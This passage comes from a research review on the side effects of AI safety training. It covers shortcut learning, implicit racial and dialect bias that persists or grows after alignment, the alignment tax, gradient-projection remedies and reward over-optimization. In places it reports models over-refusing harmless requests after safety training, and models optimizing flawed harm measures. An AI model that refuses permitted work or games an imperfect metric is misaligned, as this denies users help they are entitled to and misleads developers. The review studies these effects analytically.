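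The standard versions of these remedies need group labels, at least for a validation set, so someone has to record which shortcuts appear in each image. Incomplete labels produce the Whac-a-Mole effect. When Li and colleagues balanced the groups using only object labels, accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell from about 82% to 33%.

Some methods try to guess the groups. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, since a shortcut probably misled it there. But networks learn different shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Using the mistakes from the first pass reduced errors from misleading backgrounds but widened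 the accuracy gap for misleading objects, and using those from the second pass did the reverse.

Training on edited images needs no group labels, but it requires good edits and some knowledge of the true feature, which cannot be identified from the data alone. With exact edits for both shortcuts, Alavi's method reached 94.1% accuracy in the worst UrbanCars group, versus 86.9% for last-layer retraining with group labels. With edits made by an image generator, it reached only 72.0%, mainly because many edits failed to change the shortcut.

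### Evidence from language models

These experiments all used images. In Alavi's one test on text, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Training on 12 kinds of rewritten sentences raised accuracy on a harder test from 59.0% to 64.7%, but the experiment did not examine whether correcting one shortcut made other errors worse. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, lists how shortcuts affect each other as a topic for future research. There seems to be no direct evidence from safety training.

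The gender-bias experiment by Paraschou and colleagues comes closest to showing this effect. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the training raised average accuracy by 11.4 points on questions whose answer is in the text, but by only 3.7 points on ambiguous ones. The model got significantly worse on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation, disability and physical appearance. The researchers suspect that before this training, the models often declined to pick a person even when the text gave the answer.

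If so, that caution would have produced right answers to ambiguous questions by accident, and reducing it could have exposed errors it had hidden. This would be the Whac-a-Mole effect in a language model. One could check this by looking at the unambiguous versions of the ambiguous questions that the model started getting wrong. If the original model had answered "not answerable" to those too, its earlier right answers probably came from caution rather than reading the text.

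Chand and colleagues propose a different explanation for the side effects they found when reducing one kind of bias. They think a model's internal representations of gender, race and religion overlap, so changing one disturbs the others. The largest improvements and the largest declines were both in religion. But the test had only 78 items on religion, so one changed answer moved the score by more than a point, and chance may explain some of these swings. The researchers also steered, prompted or edited finished models, which is not the same as safety training.

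In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the matched examples that reduced over-refusal also led the model to answer more harmful requests. The model may previously have refused some of those requests only because of a harmless feature they contained. The matched examples may also have made it less inclined to refuse anything. If the first explanation is right, the harmful requests that the model newly answers should mostly share topics or phrases with the matched examples.

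## Explicit bias that falls while implicit bias rises

Training a model to avoid harm can lower one measure of a bias while raising another measure of the same bias. The model may stop agreeing with racist statements but pair the word "black" with weapons more often than before.

### Asking directly and indirectly

An explicit test of bias states a stereotype and asks the model whether it agrees. An implicit test gives the model a task in which the stereotype could affect the answer, without stating it. Psychologists use implicit tests because people may not admit to a prejudice. In the best-known one, the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing keys, and they respond faster when things they associate share a key.

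Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted this test by recording a model's choices instead of its speed. A prompt gives the model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office". The model has to write one of the names after each word. The score is

share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit it − 1.

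It is 1 if every choice follows the stereotype, −1 if every choice goes against it, and about 0 if the stereotype makes no difference.

In explicit bias tests, when a question did not contain enough information to pick out one person, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. But in one pairing task, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, all trained with human feedback, and found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

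Another indirect method gives the model a cue to someone's group without naming it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed models a tweet in African American English or its translation into standard English. They then measured how likely the models were to describe the speaker with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

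### One model before and after alignment

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B for explicit and implicit bias before and after alignment. Alignment here means all the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, including training to follow instructions and to avoid harm.

The study used 9,232 prompts, written in matched pairs. A typical implicit prompt lists a walkman and a grenade and asks the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. The matching explicit prompt asks how much the model agrees with a statement that links one color word to the grenade and the other to the walkman. Other prompts use unpleasant adjectives or words for guilt instead of weapons. The two prompts in a pair have similar wording and length, so a difference in the results should come from whether the question is implicit or explicit.

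| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated explicit agreement, while the implicit result moved from 14 points above neutral to 41 points above it.

Two variations suggest why. When Sun and colleagues told the aligned model to consider "black" and "white" purely as colors, the implicit result was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction. When they replaced the words with names that signal race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the result fell to 38.5%, which is below neutral and means the model gave the negative word to the white name more often than to the Black one.

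### Reading "black" as a color

Sun and colleagues propose that the aligned model has learned to respond cautiously to race, but interprets "black" and "white" in a word list as colors. The list therefore doesn't trigger that caution, and the model falls back on the associations it learned from ordinary text. If so, the model has learned a shortcut like those behind over-refusal, but here the missing surface cue leads to too little caution rather than too much.

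To check whether the model interprets "black" and "white" as races or colors, the researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. They ran the model on a word-pairing prompt and saved its activations (the numbers it computes internally) for the two words. They then ran a second prompt that asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or color, and replaced the placeholder's activations with the saved ones. If the saved activations represent a color, the model should become more likely to answer "color".

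The score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over the network's layers. A positive score means the model treats the words more as colors. In the aligned model, the score was 0.188 for ordinary word-pairing prompts, 0.189 when the prompt said to think of colors, and −0.345 for names. The first two scores are nearly equal, which is good evidence that the aligned model treats the words as colors by default.

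The evidence that alignment caused this is weaker. The unaligned model scored −0.022 on the ordinary prompts, which Sun and colleagues interpret as awareness of both meanings. But it also scored −0.022 when told to think of colors and −0.038 for names like DeShawn, which few people would take for a color. A score near zero in every condition may mean that the unaligned model is bad at answering the question about the placeholder.

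A second method avoids the forced choice between race and color by having the model describe its own internal states in words. After alignment, descriptions concerning race fell by 74% on implicit prompts and by 60% on explicit prompts. The aligned model answers explicit prompts carefully, so fewer such descriptions do not always mean more bias. Explicit prompts still produced about twice as many of them as implicit prompts, which may have been enough to make the model careful.

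### Restoring the racial reading

If the model is biased because it overlooks race, making it notice race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tested this on the aligned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which paired "black" with the negative word 97.3% of the time.

The researchers saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the text "Race: black and white", then inserted them into the word-pairing prompts. This reduced the share of biased pairings to 71.2%. The share fell most for weapons, from 90% to 57.5%. Inserting the activations in early layers worked best, and inserting them after layer 18 of 32 had little or no effect.

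The result fits the explanation, but overwriting a model's activations can also disrupt the model, which would move its choices towards 50%. Inserting activations from "Color: black and white" in the same way would help distinguish between these two possibilities. If the explanation is right, those activations should leave the bias unchanged.

The second intervention fine-tuned the model on 431 examples. Each began with a sentence that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, such as a question about whether black and white get the same consideration at work, and continued with a statement about racial inequality. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%, slightly past neutral. Explicit bias also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% when the researchers changed only the early layers. This version gave no clear answer to 3.7% of the explicit prompts, up from 0.7%. When they changed the late layers or all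 of them, the figure was about 17%.

Fine-tuning reduced the bias more than inserting activations did, but the result is harder to interpret. The training examples taught the model both to treat the words as racial and to talk about discrimination, and either could have caused the reduction.

The patching and both interventions used the 8B model, whose explicit bias was 61.1%, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The researchers therefore studied the mechanism in a model that does not show the contrast between explicit and implicit bias that the mechanism is supposed to explain. The results make it plausible that overlooking race contributes to biased pairings, but they are weaker evidence of why alignment lowered explicit bias and raised implicit bias in the 70B model.

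### More biased, or better at the task?

The unaligned model may have had the same associations all along and been worse at sorting words. Base models often follow instructions poorly, and arbitrary answers pull the result towards 50%. Suppose a stereotype decides a share f of the answers and the rest are coin flips. The share of biased pairings is then

f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2.

f is about 28% for a result of 64.1% and about 83% for 91.4%. Alignment could have produced this rise just by teaching the model to do the task consistently, without strengthening any association. Arbitrary answers would also explain why the unaligned model agreed with almost exactly half of the explicit statements. If so, alignment removed less explicit prejudice than the table suggests.

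Greater confidence alone does not explain the rise in implicit bias. Sun and colleagues always recorded the model's most likely answer, so making that answer even more likely would not change what they recorded. The unaligned model's preferences must have varied from prompt to prompt, perhaps with the order of the words.

One could test this by giving both the aligned and unaligned models harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. If alignment raises those scores as much as it raises the racial ones, it has probably made the model better at pairing words in general. Showing the unaligned model a few completed examples first would also help, so that it learns the format.

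Whether the pairings are about race is also debatable. If the aligned model treats "black" as a color, it may link the word to a revolver because of the color of guns and to misery because of a common metaphor. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but a pairing that meets it doesn't show that the model would treat Black people worse. When tested with names, the aligned model leaned slightly the other way.

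Bai and colleagues' results also suggest that the amount of bias depends on the words used to signal race. Across their eight models, racial bias was strongest for the words "black" and "dark" and weaker, though still present, for African names.

### Dialect prejudice left in place

Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback, for a bias that does not depend on the two meanings of "black". When a prompt openly mentioned African Americans, GPT-3's five strongest associations included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were all positive, including "brilliant". When a prompt only quoted a speaker of African American English, both models' strongest associations were negative.

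The researchers compared the models using crowdsourced ratings of these adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). According to the paper's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the average rating rose from −0.22 to 1.05 for open mentions. For dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. The strength of the stereotypes about AAE speakers rose from 0.153 to 0.187, which was not significant either.

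Human feedback therefore widened the gap between the two measures by improving one of them. Hofmann and colleagues also write at one point that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison does not establish that. With nine prompts per model, the 95% confidence interval for the change in covert prejudice runs from a small fall to a rise of about 60%. The two models probably also differ in ways other than human feedback.

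A prejudice that survives training unchanged is not displaced harm as defined here, but it is still a serious problem because developers who test only for open prejudice may conclude that they have removed it. Hofmann and colleagues note that common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English (AAE) and standard English equally. Reward models that make errors on AAE could add to the problem.

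A metric based on tone can miss stereotypes too. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that text that models wrote in African American English contained stereotypes about Black Americans' upbringing, yet had a more positive sentiment than text written by people.

### From associations to decisions

Word pairings matter mainly if they predict how a model treats people, so Bai and colleagues also had the models make small decisions. In one task, a model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In another, it chose which of two candidates, one Black and one white, to recommend for secretary and which for executive. The decisions were biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word pairings.

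To test whether stereotyped pairings predicted biased decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. The odds of a decision against the marginalized group were about 2.7 times as high with a fully stereotyped pairing score as with a neutral one. If the chance of such a decision was 50% with a neutral score, it would be 73% with a fully stereotyped one.

This probably overstates the connection. A model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" may give her the wedding workshop to stay consistent with its own text. Separate prompts would remove that influence. Larger models also had more biased pairings but not more biased decisions, which gives little support to a close link.

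GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it had to choose between people. For example, it nearly always agreed that female students should study science, but it favored men for science when choosing between a man and a woman.

The evidence connecting dialect to decisions is more direct, because Hofmann and colleagues measured both with the same tweets. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English (AAE) and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE writers and 22.8% of standard English writers. They also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. No court would decide a case this way, and most of the models were already old in 2024, but the results show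 that dialect alone can change a model's judgment of a person.

### Results from newer models

Several studies from 2026 confirm that newer models still make stereotyped associations. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' pairing test on 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

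| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, though the OpenAI figures compare two different models. Reasoning made the least difference for skin tone, where the words "dark" and "light" have everyday meanings, and the most for race and guilt. This fits the idea that a model's caution depends on whether it recognizes that a question concerns a social group. Reasoning did not reduce associations between ordinary words such as "restore" and pleasant words, so it does not weaken associations in general.

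Measured implicit bias depends heavily on the type of test. In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) gave models a sorting task with correct answers and checked whether they made more mistakes when the categories went against gender stereotypes. For words about careers and family, accuracy was 8.6 percentage points lower with those categories for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.7 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only 0.4 points lower for GPT-5, which could be chance. A model can have strong associations and still pass this test, because it only has to follow the sorting rule.

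A high pairing score is not always a sign of prejudice. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) had models pair names with words from Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch that developed among migrant communities. GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 for linking Straattaal to names that suggest a migrant background, but this link is partly factual knowledge about who tends to speak it. The same models also rated Straattaal speakers as lower in social class, which could do more harm than the link to migrant names.

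None of these three studies compared the same model before and after alignment. They show that implicit bias persists, but the evidence that alignment increases it still comes mainly from Llama 3.

### Recognizing race where it matters

Sun and colleagues' results are a reason not to remove the concept of race from a model, since a model that can't recognize race can't detect when its answer depends on it. Their fine-tuning experiment suggests teaching the model to recognize race instead. Asking the model to reconsider may also help sometimes. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT identified the bias in its own word pairings when prompted to reflect, but Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 mostly failed to detect such bias when they asked it to check its answers.

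A model that recognizes a dialect is not always less biased against it. In the Straattaal test, naming the language varieties and the ethnic groups raised the models' scores. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with AAE in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the AAE versions worse, and the gap generally grew when they saw both versions together. Labeling the dialects widened that gap further in two models, but when the models saw one tweet at a time, labels narrowed it in two.

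A label identifies the dialect but doesn't indicate that dialect should not affect the rating. Kondapally and colleagues tried to train Llama 3.1 8B to ignore dialect by fine-tuning it to give each AAE tweet the rating it had given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets singly, the gap between dialects shrank for six of the 12 traits. When it saw both versions side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The training data contained only ratings of single tweets, so adding side-by-side comparisons would be an obvious next step.

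Training should also include cases where race is irrelevant. After Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning, the model brought up "Black and White racial perspectives" in response to simple word lists. Such a response would annoy someone asking about chess pieces or paint. Developers could pair questions in which "black" describes a person with similar questions in which it describes an object, and teach the model to consider race only in the first kind. They would then need to test the model's decisions about people as well as its word pairings, using names and dialect as cues to race.

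## Limits of capacity and conflicts between training goals

Safety training can weaken a model's other abilities even when everything it teaches is correct, because it changes the same weights that store those abilities. Researchers measure the resulting loss, called the alignment tax, as the model's score on ordinary tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. They have three explanations for it, which are easy to confuse. The model may be too small to hold both behaviors, the updates for two goals may change shared weights in opposite directions, or later training may overwrite what the model learned earlier.

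### A model with two weights

Take a model with only two weights, u and v, and two goals. Each goal has a loss that is zero when the model meets it:

reasoning loss = (u + v − 1)²

safety loss = (u + 2v + 1)²

Setting u = 3 and v = −2 makes both losses zero, so this model has enough capacity for both goals. If v is fixed at 0, it does not, because the reasoning loss is zero only at u = 1 and the safety loss only at u = −1. No training method can then make both losses zero, and the best compromise, u = 0, leaves each at 1.

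Goals can conflict even when capacity is sufficient. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. At u = v = 0, the reasoning gradient is (−2, −2) and the safety gradient is (2, 4). Their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, is (−2 × 2) + (−2 × 4) = −12. A negative inner product means that a small training step towards one goal leads away from the other. Here, subtracting 0.01 times the safety gradient from the weights lowers the safety loss from 1 to 0.81 but raises the reasoning loss from 1 to about 1.12.

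Forgetting happens when training on the first goal has stopped. Suppose the model has reached u = 1 and v = 0, where the reasoning loss is zero, and developers then train it on safety alone. The weights end up at u = 0.6 and v = −0.8, which meets the safety goal but raises the reasoning loss to 1.44. Training on both goals together would have satisfied both. The test for conflict does not detect the problem at the first step, because the reasoning gradient is zero there, but the inner product turns negative as soon as the weights move.

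### What compressed models lose first

The most direct evidence about capacity comes from image classifiers that researchers shrank. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained networks to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and pruned the networks by setting a share of their weights to zero. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effects of pruning from chance.

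Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but in 170 categories the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average. Removing 90% lowered overall accuracy to 72.6% and raised the number of such categories to 637. Some categories did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains. On a simpler task with ten categories, removing 90% of the weights significantly affected just two, presumably because the remaining weights were nearly enough.

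Some of the accuracy lost to pruning was not worth keeping because some images were badly labeled. Human reviewers found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the images that the pruned and unpruned networks classified differently, compared with 9% of other images.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) compared the effects of compression on different groups of people, using networks trained to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the networks wrongly classified people as blond rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for everyone else. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images.

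These percentages sound worse than they are, since the false positive rate for men rose only from 0.93% to about 1.4%. The total error rate, which also counts missed blonds, rose by about 24% for both men and others. The differences by age are more convincing. Total errors rose by 36% for people not labeled young and by 21% for young people. Among men, they rose by 49% for those not labeled young and by 8% for the young.

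Accuracy probably falls first on rare cases because training minimizes the average loss. If a group supplies 1% of the examples, a distinction that matters only for that group affects the average a hundredth as much as an equally useful one that matters for everybody. A network without the capacity for both will lose the rare one. The same reasoning suggests that a language model short of capacity would lose African American English (AAE) before standard English. But these experiments removed weights from image classifiers, which differs from training a full-sized language model on an additional behavior.

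### Size and the alignment tax

The best-known evidence on size in language models comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained Anthropic's early models of various sizes to be helpful and harmless, then compared each with its original version on seven tests of knowledge and language. Training lowered the small models' scores. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it had some.

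A shortage of capacity in small models could explain this, but Bai, Jones and colleagues suggest instead that larger models may need to change less to learn the same behavior, because they learn more efficiently from fine-tuning and are less prone to forgetting. The training also taught the models to follow instructions, which probably helped them on tests without worked examples and could have hidden a small loss.

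The conflict between the two goals is clearer in their reward models. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the more harmless answer, and the reverse was also true. Among reward models trained on both kinds of data, larger ones did better on both goals and were less affected by the ratio of the two kinds. Greater size therefore seems to reduce the conflict, perhaps because a larger model can use different weights for each goal.

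The effect of size also depends on the risk. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much training compute Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters each needed to reach a fixed safety target. For correcting false answers, the compute hardly changed with size. For correcting expressed risky attitudes, it grew roughly as the 0.48th power of size, so a model ten times larger needed about three times the compute. For sycophancy, the results were too uncertain to tell whether the compute grew more slowly than model size. These figures measure training effort rather than lost ability, but they give reason to doubt that a single rule relates size to the difficulty of safety training.

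### The same model with different safety data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that the choice of safety data matters a great deal for a model of a given size, so capacity is not the whole explanation. They started from s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned one copy on 1,000 examples from DirectRefusal, their own dataset, in which a short, fixed thought precedes every refusal, and another on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, which contain long reasoning.

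| Model | Accuracy on math and science | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 30.9 points and SafeChain lowered it by 7.1. The models were the same size, so size cannot explain the difference. But DirectRefusal also made the model much safer, so one could argue that more safety takes up more capacity.

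Results for another model, LIMO, weaken that argument. Training on SafeChain lowered its accuracy on hard science questions by 8.1 points, yet its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, trained by DeepSeek, lost only 1.0 point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because another DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so they resembled what the model already produced.

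Forgetting explains the pattern better. In DirectRefusal training, the model made five passes over examples that contained only short reasoning. Afterward, it did worse than it had before it learned to reason, probably because it no longer tended to reason at length.

*Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains a similar case. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 91% to 24%, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge hardly changed (68.6% to 67.8%). In sample answers, fine-tuned models gave a number without showing their work. One answered 66 when asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes, but the correct answer was 81. The models also began to refuse some harmless problems. Because the model kept its general knowledge but stopped showing its work, the drop in math accuracy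 more likely came from a change in how it answers than from a lack of capacity.

### Changing the updates

If the trouble is conflict or forgetting, developers can try to remove the part of each safety update that does the damage. When the inner product of the safety gradient s and the reasoning gradient r is negative, the smallest correction that removes the conflict is

corrected s = s − (s · r / |r|²) × r,

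where s · r is the inner product and |r| the length of r. Mathematicians call this a projection. In the two-weight model, it turns the safety gradient (2, 4) into (−1, 1). A step of 0.01 times this gradient leaves the reasoning loss at exactly 1, but it lowers the safety loss only to 0.98 instead of 0.81.

For small steps, the corrected update keeps a fraction 1 − cos²θ of the safety progress, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. That fraction is 10% in this example because the gradients point in nearly opposite directions. More steps would eventually bring the safety loss to zero without harming reasoning, but with a fixed amount of training, protecting reasoning can leave the model less safe.

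**SAVeR²**

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in reinforcement learning, training on safety questions, reasoning problems and harmless requests together. A language model grades the safety of the reasoning and of the answer separately, and the projection corrects the safety gradient whenever it conflicts with the reasoning gradient.

For a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average general ability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. For the 14-billion-parameter version, safety rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and general ability from 73.4 to 73.8. These results are good evidence that models of these sizes have enough capacity for both safety and general ability.

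The paper's claim that the safety tax was effectively eliminated is too strong. The 7B model's score on 166 programming problems fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, or about ten fewer problems solved. The model also refused 22.3% of harmless requests, up from 4.7%. Without training on harmless requests, it would have refused 47.7%, but that training lowered safety by about 3 points.

The projection made only a modest difference. Without it, the score on 500 math problems was 90.6% instead of 93.1%, and the programming score was 32.5% instead of 33.7%. Measured safety was also slightly lower without it, so the projection did not trade safety for ability in this experiment. Other parts of the method, including practice on reasoning problems throughout, preserved most of the ability.

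**Protecting several abilities**

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the alignment tax mainly as forgetting. Every few steps, its method computes gradients on small samples of data about helpfulness and truthfulness, then removes the parts of the safety update that lie along those gradients. This also removes parts that would have improved helpfulness or truthfulness, whereas SAVeR² removes only the parts that conflict.

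The tests of the projection method used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one series, the models were fine-tuned on safe answers and then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers and no separate reward model. Ordinary training lowered Qwen's accuracy in following precise instructions from 64.3% to 51.9%, while the projection kept it at 64.0% with little change in safety. Llama's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with ordinary training and to 57.7% with the projection. But Llama's score on the WildChat safety test was 45.8 with the projection and 59.4 without it.

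The paper's headline figure for Qwen, a rise in average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%, needs careful interpretation because one test accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points of improvement. The figure averages relative changes over ten tests, and Qwen initially answered only 3.3% of the factual questions in this one correctly. Ordinary training lowered that score to 0.5%, while the projection kept it at 3.0%.

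Updating the protected directions during DPO was important. Accuracy on the factual questions was 3.4% when the researchers updated them every five steps, but only 1.5% when they computed them once, before DPO. We would expect this from the two-weight model, since a gradient computed at the starting point soon stops describing what later steps will damage.

A simpler remedy for forgetting is to mix ordinary examples back into the training data. This preserved factual accuracy about as well as the projection did, but in plain fine-tuning of Qwen it reduced the score for rejecting forbidden requests from 90.5 to 70.4. Training also took about four hours, compared with three for the projection.

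**Training only some attention heads**

Cai and colleagues leave most of the model unchanged and train only a quarter of its attention heads, the small units a language model uses to relate each word to earlier ones. For each head, they compute a conflict score between 0 and 1 from the angle between its safety and general-ability gradients. They multiply this score by a measure of how much general accuracy depends on the head, relative to how much refusals depend on it, and train the heads with the lowest products.

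The table gives average general ability followed by average safety, both out of 100.

| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Quarter with most conflict | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
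| Quarter with least conflict | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

In all three models, training the heads with the least conflict preserved more ability than training those with the most, which supports the idea that conflict is concentrated in particular parts of the model. But training a random quarter of the heads avoided most of the loss of ability caused by training all of them, and selecting heads for low conflict preserved only another 2 to 4 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from changing less of the model.

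Cai and colleagues' method preserved safety in Llama, but compared with training all the heads, it lowered safety by 7 points in Qwen and 8 in Mistral, although they write that it does not compromise safety. An existing projection method applied to all heads lowered safety more, by 12 points in Qwen and 14 in Mistral, while preserving about as much ability as their method did in Qwen and more in Mistral. Whether these trade-offs are worthwhile depends on the use. Reasoning ability matters more in a math tutor than in a public chatbot that mostly answers simple questions.

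### Training on one value shifts others

The values developers want a model to hold can also conflict with each other. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) used a psychological theory that sorts human motives into ten basic values, such as security, power, tradition and benevolence. They wrote thousands of everyday scenes with possible actions and asked models to rate the actions from 1 to 5, before and after trying to strengthen or weaken one value in the model. They checked whether the ratings for other values shifted in the same scenes.

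Three of the four models received only example prompts. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, was also trained to favor power less. Partway through DPO, the target value had moved by 0.120 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the score for how strongly the values shifted together was 0.126. By the end of training, that score had risen to 0.158, while the target value's shift had fallen slightly to 0.109.

The ties were weak, however, since with ten values a score of 0.158 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.05 between the shifts in two values. The score also counts every joint shift as a tax, including welcome ones, such as a model coming to favor power less and benevolence more. The study is evidence that developers cannot adjust one value in complete isolation, but it does not establish that the other shifts harmed anyone.

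### When lost ability is displaced harm

Poor answers count as harm under the definition used here, so a loss of ability can be displaced harm. If safety training makes a model slightly worse at contest mathematics for everyone, it seems more useful to call that a trade-off, because ordinary tests will show the loss and developers can weigh it against the added safety. A loss that falls mainly on one group is different because it may not show in the average score. If a test contained as little AAE as Welbl and colleagues' training data (0.07%), a 30-point drop on the AAE questions would lower the overall score by about 0.02 points.

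Sun, Zhang and colleagues report a result close to displaced harm in the strict sense. When they fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for safety, its score for rejecting forbidden requests rose from 38.4 to 86.5, but its score on a test of stereotypes, where higher is better, fell from 94.4 to 79.3. DPO lowered the stereotype score further, to 65.5. The versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters showed no such decline.

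The same small model was large enough for both behaviors, since it scored 96.7 on stereotypes and 85.4 on forbidden requests when the researchers used their projection. Ordinary training had failed to combine them. Size was not the only factor, since DPO also lowered the stereotype score of Llama 3.1 8B from 89.9 to 70.3. The projection helped that model much less, raising its score only to 75.9.

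A projection protects only the abilities that developers include in the reference data. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues protected helpfulness alone during DPO, Qwen answered 1.9% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 3.2% when they protected truthfulness. To preserve more of the safety update, SAVeR² keeps only the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety for that step, so the abilities most at risk may get the least protection. To preserve a model's ability in AAE, developers would have to put AAE text in the reference data and make sure the method doesn't discard it, which none of these experiments tried.

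## Over-optimizing an imperfect or incomplete measure of harm

Over-optimization means continuing to improve a metric after gains in it stop reducing harm. It can happen only when the measure is flawed, whereas training goals can conflict even when developers measure each of them perfectly.

A measure of harm can be wrong, as when a classifier scores harmless sentences as toxic. Strong optimization then favors texts that the classifier misjudges. A measure can also be accurate but incomplete, as when a developer counts insults but doesn't check whether the model still answers questions well. Training then reduces insults but makes the answers worse. A better classifier helps only with the first problem.

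### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose a developer has a model write many answers and keeps those with the best safety scores, where each score is the answer's true safety plus random noise. The answers that win are safer than average, but they also had luckier noise than average, so they are less safe than they look. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that if both quantities follow normal distributions, the share of the measured gain that is real is

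variance of true safety / (variance of true safety + variance of noise).

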